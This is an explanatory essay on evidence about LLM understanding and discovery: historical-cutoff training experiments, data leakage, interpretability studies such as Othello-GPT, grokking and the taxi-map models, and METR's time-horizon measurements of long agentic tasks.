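With a cutoff date, researchers don't have to decide which ideas to delete from the training data. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. 张 reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI. Another version, discussed in 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), uses a 1901 cutoff and tests whether the model can produce special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory.

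Text from before a discovery can already contain parts of it. Einstein reached the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, according to 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026). By 1911 he had used it to calculate how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. To arrive at general relativity, a model trained on everything published through 1911 would only have to work out the later part of the theory.

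The bending of starlight offers a way to tell the two parts apart. For light that grazes the Sun, Einstein's 1911 argument and the finished theory give

1911: 2GM ÷ (c²R) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds

1915: 4GM ÷ (c²R) ≈ 1.75 arcseconds

where G is the gravitational constant, c the speed of light, and M and R the Sun's mass and radius. A model that answered 0.87 might be repeating Einstein's 1911 paper. To derive 1.75, it would have to work out that gravity curves space as well as affecting time.

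Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that LLMs will fail such tests. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which derives a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Zahavy accepts that an LLM could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but argues that Einstein had too little data to reach those assumptions by induction and that nobody can deduce a theory's starting premises. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar case about Max Planck, whose assumption that energy is exchanged in separate amounts had no basis in classical physics.

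The argument from scarce data shows that Einstein didn't find general relativity by fitting a curve, but it doesn't rule out an LLM proposing hypotheses, because a model can combine old ideas in many ways and discard the combinations that contradict observation. One participant in the angular momentum discussion thought that creativity is mostly this process. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that choosing among new ideas is harder than producing them, because few people can judge which strange idea deserves years of work, and that LLM training favours the consensus. Einstein thought about relativity for a decade, and a model that answers a prompt in a few minutes has no chance to show such persistence.

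### What Machina Mirabilis produced

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the experiment in 2026 with Machina Mirabilis, a 3.3-billion-parameter model. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then described landmark experiments to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model mostly failed. Hla reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. But it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds like the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905.

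Einstein's idea was much more specific. It gives the greatest energy an electron can have when it leaves the metal:

electron energy = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant, ν the frequency of the light and W the energy an electron needs to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light delivers 3.1 electronvolts at a time, so electrons come out with up to 0.8. Red light delivers only 1.8, so it releases none, however bright it is. "Independent pulses" predicts none of this unless the model also links a pulse's energy to the light's frequency.

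The phrase also has precedents from before 1900. Newton described light as a stream of particles, and in 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. If Hla's corpus included texts like these, the model could have reused an old description to answer a new question.

Picking out the best of many answers can make such an answer look more impressive than it is. If a model produces a promising phrase by luck once in 200 answers, someone who reads 500 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A fairer test would set the marking rules in advance and mix in control questions about effects that the wave theory explains well, such as interference. If the model proposed independent pulses just as often on the control questions, the phrase would be a verbal habit.

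Hla's prompts also supplied part of the reasoning. For general relativity, they included Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Someone in a sealed elevator accelerating through empty space sees a dropped apple fall just as it would on Earth, which suggests the equivalence principle. Thinking of the elevator is the kind of jump Zahavy says LLMs cannot make, and the model didn't have to make it because Hla included the elevator in the prompt. Even describing only the photoelectric effect is a hint, because it singles out one of the many puzzles of the time as important.

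Later training may have contributed more. Hla continued training the base model on physics texts and example answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. His model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails on evidence for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. This version therefore practised on the kind of puzzle the experiment poses. If its answers were judged using modern physics, the rewards also gave the model some of that knowledge. It scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but he chose the point in training where that score peaked, which inflates the result.

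Another of his model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard 22-billion-token model was trained on some text from after 1900. Hla trained a cleaner version and also a model with a later cutoff, *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron. Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity by 1904, so *GPT-1905* could write them down without discovering anything. To discover special relativity, it would have to give up the ether and the universal time that Lorentz kept.

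### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To measure the effect of using old text, they trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing.

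The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcriptions and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap. The comparison shows how much of a model's failure on a discovery test might come from the quality of its training text.

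They also tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program. They gave pairs of old-text and modern models, in increasing sizes, a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though their results improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples.

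In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a system that copied the function and changed one symbol at random could also succeed within 100 attempts.

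A slightly harder cipher would be more informative, because changing a sign would not be enough to turn the encoder into a decoder. Suppose the encoder numbers the letters from 0 to 25, multiplies each number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26. To decode a letter, a program must subtract 3, multiply by 21 and again keep the remainder. Multiplying by 21 undoes multiplying by 5 because 5 × 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

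Levine and colleagues suggest three future tests of invention: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography. The programming results fall far short of all three.

### Too little old text, and too much from later

The table compares the main English-language models with Ranke-4B, whose developers trained versions with several cutoffs.

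| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books (Willison, 2026). Even that small model needed more than twice as much text, by a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The figures for TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project with 3.1 billion words of Polish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie and 680 times as many as Machina Mirabilis. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than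 a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Much of the old text is also badly transcribed. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

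Inserted facts are one form of leakage, the presence of later knowledge in a model that is supposed to lack it. A modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues' own results show that Talkie contains knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany, and that an earlier version contained the fact that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. These results contradict their description of models like theirs as "contamination-free by construction". One modern footnote on curved space might be enough to spoil a test about general relativity.

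Modern influence can also enter when a model is trained to hold conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Talkie's answers during this stage, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. After this training, an early version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles.

Researchers have two main checks for leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, applies both to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It measures the probability a model assigns to a description of each event and tests whether the model can recall the event. If a model recalls events from after its cutoff, its training data probably included later text, but a failure to recall them does not rule out leakage.

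A rise in surprise at later events also doesn't prove that a model's cutoff is clean. Events after 1930 are more surprising to Talkie on average, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, even though it has learned some facts from after 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found a rise even in a model trained on text that included the history used for the test.

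### Hiding the discovery from a modern model

Disguising the discovery and testing a modern model takes fewer resources. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But a model may still recognise the discovery.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model was given two explanations of the same evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted it. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether. The model was right 87% of the time over 60 trials with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when every name was replaced.

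The model still scored 100% on relativity without names, because the expression 1 ÷ √(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Its accuracy without names on the other four cases was only 35%. Removing names can therefore fail to disguise the famous discovery that people most want to test.

Changing the names does more than prevent the model from relying on memory. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on the two of the five cases that were invented, which it could not have remembered from the history of science. As with the disguised Blocksworld problems, the original names probably carried information that a person would use too.

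### What success or failure would show

Shalyt and colleagues value these tests because they can help separate two explanations for AI's failure to produce a new theory as deep as general relativity. The systems may lack the ability, or physics may have no more simple theories that experiments can check. We know that in 1911 there was such a theory left to find and that a person could find it. If a system rediscovered it but produced nothing comparable today, the obstacle might be the remaining problems rather than the system's ability. Shalyt and colleagues also recommend artificial worlds with hidden laws, which avoid the leakage problem. In one such experiment, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each one, according to 张.

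Failure in a historical test is informative only if the model was otherwise good enough to succeed. If a modern twin trained on text about general relativity still can't explain it or calculate the 1.75 arcseconds, the old-text model's failure shows only that models of that size are too weak. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model as small as Machina Mirabilis would fail 99% of the time if larger LLMs could make such discoveries, and 99.99% of the time if no LLM could. Its failure would lower a forecaster's probability that larger LLMs can make them only from 50% to 49.8%.

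A clean success would be much stronger evidence, but its strength would still depend on how much help the examiners gave. If they chose the observations, success would show that the model could find an explanation, but not that it could find the right question. They could give less help by providing the whole library of the period and letting the model request the results of experiments that were possible at the time. They should also test several discoveries, including obscure ones, and choose them after training. Otherwise developers could adjust the training and prompts until the model produced a famous answer. Frontier models have already produced new results in mathematics and science, but they had access to the modern literature.

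A system could fail Hassabis's test and still match a capable human, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A failure therefore wouldn't rule out AGI. Benson-Tilsen's smaller experiment, though he found it hard to specify, is closer to the definition of AGI, because ordinary physics students learn to use angular momentum from a few examples.

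## Evidence from inside the model

On a model-based account, understanding depends on the structure that produces a system's answers. A programmer can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by reading their code, but a neural network has no code of this kind. Its developers can see every weight and every number it computes, though these came from training and few mean anything on their own. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do.

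### Reading a network and changing it

As an LLM processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Two numbers would mark a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some property off that point. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

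score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. To build a probe for French, researchers run the model on many French and other passages and adjust w and b until French passages score above zero and the rest below. Then they test the probe on new passages.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. A complicated probe may also compute the property on its own from traces of the input. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and testing them on networks with random weights.

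Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. For example, they might push the activations for an English passage in the direction associated with French and see whether the model continues in French. Because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, they compare the edit with a random one of the same size. An edit that produces one specific, predicted change is much better evidence than one that only makes the output worse.

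### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings of both kinds to argue that LLMs have some forms of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers: concepts, the state of the world, and principles.

A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, though the test used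 a strength that never occurs in normal use.

The second tier covers facts about the world and how they change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A legal move in Othello must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour, so working out the current position from the moves requires tracking every flip. The model nearly always outputs a legal move, even in games that begin with an opening its developers had removed from the training data.

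*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nonlinear probes could read the state of each square from the activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes failed, which left open the possibility that the nonlinear probes were computing part of the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of that doubt by changing the labels. Linear probes worked well when trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours.

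Both teams then edited the board encoded in the model's activations, for example by flipping a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one. A system that relied only on memorised move lists would be unlikely to do this, so the result is strong evidence for an internal board.

The model relies on more than its internal representation of the board. Other researchers found narrow rules in it, including one that updates certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbours occupied. The model also seems to rely less on the board representation in the last few moves, when a simpler method may be enough. Othello is also a small, closed world, with 64 squares and no hidden information.

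### From memorised sums to a method

The third tier is grasping the principle behind many facts. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so a table could hold them all.

At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

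Nanda's team worked out the new method from the network's weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. The number a becomes A = 2πka ÷ 113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the numbers go round, and b becomes B in the same way. The network then combines the angles using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

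It gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1. The network doesn't need a separate step to calculate the remainder, because 126 steps around a circle of 113 steps end at the same point as 13 steps.

One circle isn't precise enough. With k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 13. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of k. The table shows how even two circles help, using values of k chosen for illustration.

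| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The team also switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training to test the memorised answers and the circles separately. The circle method had formed gradually, well before accuracy jumped. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers. A training penalty on large weights favoured a compact method over a big table of memorised answers, and the networks grokked consistently only with this penalty.

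The network started out like LOOK-UP and ended up like EQUATION. This is the clearest evidence that training on examples can produce a general method, but it doesn't show how often that happens in LLMs, which are rarely trained on the same text thousands of times.

### Whether the taxi model has a map

The Manhattan study looked like equally clear evidence on the other side. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained some models on the shortest routes through Manhattan and others on random walks. All the models almost always gave a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their activations in at least 91% of cases.

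The team argued that neither result shows a coherent map. They illustrated this with a version of Connect-4, the game of dropping discs into columns, played on a grid 1,000 rows high. Few columns fill before the game ends, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test, called compression, checks whether a model allows the same onward routes after any two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. The random-walk model passed about half the time. Replacing 1% of the turns with detours reduced the share of valid rides from the shortest-route model from 99% to about two-thirds. The impossible street map came from the random-walk model. To check whether occasional slips could explain the map, the researchers added random errors to correct rides at the model's error rate. The resulting map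 was much closer to the real one.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination and should go east. The researchers replace the activation direction for that corner with the one for the corner one block south of the destination. If the model uses its map, it should now go north. In 200 such cases, the model made the move that suited the edited position 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and made it only 8% of the time when the researchers substituted a random corner.

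The model also represents the streets internally. When the researchers put in an intersection and gave the model a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. A separate set of activations indicates the direction of the destination. Without these activations, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places. Probes could also recover each intersection's latitude and longitude, but the team did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

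#### How a model with a map gets lost

The model stores its 4,516 intersections as overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. A strong signal for one intersection therefore slightly raises the signals for others. Training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the map began about 32 moves away. On long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakened and another could exceed it, and the model then made a turn that would have been legal only elsewhere.

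When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The model's errors cluster on difficult rides, which may be why randomly scattered errors damaged the reconstructed map less than the model's did. The compression test was misleading for a similar reason. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same corner, yet 94 pairs failed the test.

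These results weaken the evidence from the impossible map. The illustrative fall in the probability of a map, from 50% to 6%, assumed that a model with a coherent map would produce such a bad reconstruction only 5% of the time. But a model can have a good map and still lose track of its position. If that raises the 5% to, say, 50%, and the figure for a model using local rules stays at 80%, the probability falls only to 38%. The interventions are then strong evidence for a map.

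The models trained on shortest routes are different. The table compares all three kinds. "Noisy" routes are the shortest ones after random changes to the street lengths. In the detour test, the researchers made the model take its least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time for much of the ride.

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Long rides with no illegal turn | Success with detours |
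|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

On ordinary trips, the shortest-route model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, while the random-walk model took indirect routes. Their routes alone would suggest that the shortest-route model had the most accurate map of Manhattan, even though its map was the worst.

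The original results were not a fixed limit of this type of network either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from more layers and describes training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a model trained this way, a probe recovered 95% of its streets, compared with 82% for an ordinarily trained model of the same size.

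Vafa's team had also given LLMs logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it did badly on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow from them. The taxi result makes that score weaker evidence that GPT-4 had no coherent picture of the seats. Outsiders can't look inside the model to check because its weights are private.

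### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may contain the right structure but not use it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found* with what they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the few examples it has seen. The probe tests how a model generalises after a little extra training and, despite its name, does not read activations.

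In the Othello version, researchers give each board position a random label, 0 or 1. They train the model on 100 labelled lists of moves, have it label other lists, and repeat this with new random labels. Since an unseen board has no correct label, they compare the model's labels with each other instead of measuring accuracy. If the model relies on the board position, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label every time, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

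For the planetary version, the team trained a model on ten million sequences of planets' positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The model predicted later positions almost perfectly. The team then gave it small sets of examples of quantities calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. If the model could use Newtonian mechanics, it should have extended these examples sensibly, but it treated very similar states differently and very different states alike.

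They also trained it to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. These were the different wrong laws that Mullainathan, a member of the team, and his colleagues got from one model. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

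The team ran a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had certainly read about Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, ten of them with the force given but not labelled as a force. In one example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the force is 0.00002908. The squared distance from the Sun is 728.3, and multiplying the two gives 0.02118. This product stays the same throughout an orbit, so at (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is 656.5, the model should predict 0.02118 ÷ 656.5, or about 0.0000323. Most of the models' predictions were poor. They could surely have stated the law if asked, but they didn't recognise that it applied.

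#### Kepler's method and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the planetary model's failure on its design. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances, let alone forces.

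Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. When a model could use 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, as if the model had learned Kepler's description of orbits. When it could use only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly instead.

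A standard approximation explains why two positions are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A model given only two positions can't predict well unless it works out something equivalent to the acceleration. The design therefore all but required the model to find the force, so the result shows less about what a model discovers by itself. All the orbits also had the same central mass, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Without interventions, we also don't know whether the model uses what the probes found.

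The models that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. This is a problem for the hope that training for better predictions will lead to deeper theories. Fitting an ellipse still involves real knowledge about orbits, which LOOK-UP lacks. But you can't work out from an ellipse what would happen if a second star passed by, as you can from Newton's law.

The Othello results are also ambiguous. On the same-board measure, a transformer trained on Othello moves did no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71). But after further training on a new task, saying which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the untrained one. It had evidently learned something useful about boards. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. The taxi model groups intersections in much the same way and still has an accurate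 map, so such grouping alone doesn't show that a model lacks one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers have also traced some calculations in commercial LLMs, which are much larger than these models. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It uses several paths at once, including one that estimates the rough size of the answer, about 92, and another that works out that the last digit is 5. Beckmann and Queloz mention a third, which gives the last two digits. Yet when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

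The description therefore doesn't show how Claude adds. Claude could have learned the description from the many explanations of addition in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that asks a model to explain its answer, though people can also be wrong about how they reached theirs.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that LLMs do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than with an algorithm. They sorted individual neurons by the range or pattern of digits each responds to. One neuron, for example, favours "5", "05" and "005". No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually rank the right number highest.

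The same facts support a more generous reading, that the two rough methods combine into an exact one. Any ten whole numbers in a row include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. Researchers could test this reading by raising only the size estimate by ten. Claude should then answer 105, whereas a loose collection of rules would probably make a less predictable error.

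Other work shows how a model might store numbers for this purpose. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three LLMs of different designs represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Height can record a number's size, while position around the staircase records its remainder after division. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that works out several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it calculates the remainders when the answer is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These methods aren't always reliable. GPT-J, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

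Whether we call this an algorithm or a bag of heuristics depends partly on how closely we look, since an algorithm also consists of simple steps. For forecasting, how widely the method applies matters more. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and most of them probably appear many times in an LLM's training data. There are about 8 × 10²³ sums of two twelve-digit numbers, so almost all of those will be new to the model. The model has something close to EQUATION if the same few mechanisms also handle the longer sums, but something closer to a large stock of templates if every extra digit requires its own set of rules.

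### Whether a mixture of mechanisms can count as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that an LLM is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from word-for-word memory to general methods, with no clear central control. In one study they cite, Merullo and colleagues tried to separate the two ends of this range by distinguishing weights that affect the output on many kinds of input from weights that matter only in a few cases. When they removed the second group, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. So at least part of a model's reasoning doesn't depend on the weights it uses for recitation.

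However, a model can have a mechanism that reasons correctly and still give a wrong answer, because other mechanisms also affect its output. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that work together) that correctly handles the logic of simple arguments. But when a valid argument had absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions", mechanisms that respond to the content could outweigh the circuit, making the model less likely to accept the argument. This may be one reason why models score lower on disguised or reworded problems even when they have the general skill.

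Whether a mixture of sound mechanisms and shortcuts counts as understanding depends on what we require. If one sound mechanism is enough, the network that learned modular addition qualifies, and larger models have some understanding in places. If a system must also rely on its best mechanism when a shortcut disagrees, researchers need to show that it does so, as well as find the mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz lean towards the second view on questions of trust. They argue that people can override their habits and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that LLMs don't do this in the same way.

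Human brains might not pass a very strict version of this test. People also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Someone adding 36 and 59 may remember that 6 + 9 is 15, or add 60 and take away 1, and few would say this means they don't understand addition. Researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same sum again, but they can't do this with a human brain. Requiring LLMs to use a single clean algorithm therefore holds them to a standard that no one has shown people meet. It would be fairer to require both people and LLMs to notice when a shortcut has failed and switch to a better method, which researchers can test in people through their behaviour.

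We know much less about the models that matter most to forecasters. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internal features and calculations Anthropic traced, date from 2024, and the 2026 work on taxis and orbits examined small networks trained for the purpose. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (November 2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A model that works for hours with tools keeps changing its own input, so an explanation of one sum or one move covers very little of what it does.

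## Evidence of agency: holding to a goal through long tasks

An agent that works for hours keeps reading its own earlier output, so a mistake in the first hour can mislead it in the fifth. Long tasks therefore provide evidence about agency that single questions can't, because they show whether the agent notices the mistake and gets back to its goal. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued that LLMs had made almost no progress at this. On this account, genuine agency means staying on target even after the task has become very hard to describe using the templates the agent started with. A software project may begin like thousands of others, but after months of changes it has features that no template covers. Ruthenis thought newer models simply had more templates. Their software agents still broke down once the code became complex enough, and their game-playing agents got stuck in loops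 and escaped only by accident.

In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that would work on tasks of any length. Instead, they seemed to have a fixed limit, and extending it even slightly took steeply increasing amounts of training, perhaps exponentially more. Another participant agreed that staying on track was the ability to watch, but thought models had been gaining it for years. In their view, training on many varied tasks should teach general habits that carry over to new tasks, such as checking work and dropping a failed plan.

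Later models should handle longer tasks whether models have a fixed range or are learning general habits, so that improvement alone is little evidence for one over the other. If models have a fixed range, their failure rate should rise once a task goes beyond it, their gains should stay close to the kinds of task they trained on, and each extension of the range should take more resources than the last. If they are learning general habits, their failure rate should stay level or fall as a task goes on, and their gains should spread to other kinds of task.

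### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take skilled people, because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

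METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

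log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α measures the agent's ability, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). With t in minutes, an agent with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7 would have a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes.

GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were hard enough to make the model fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

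METR has since tested stronger models but couldn't determine the limits of their abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper bound on what the model can do. METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked automatically.

#### How solid the numbers are

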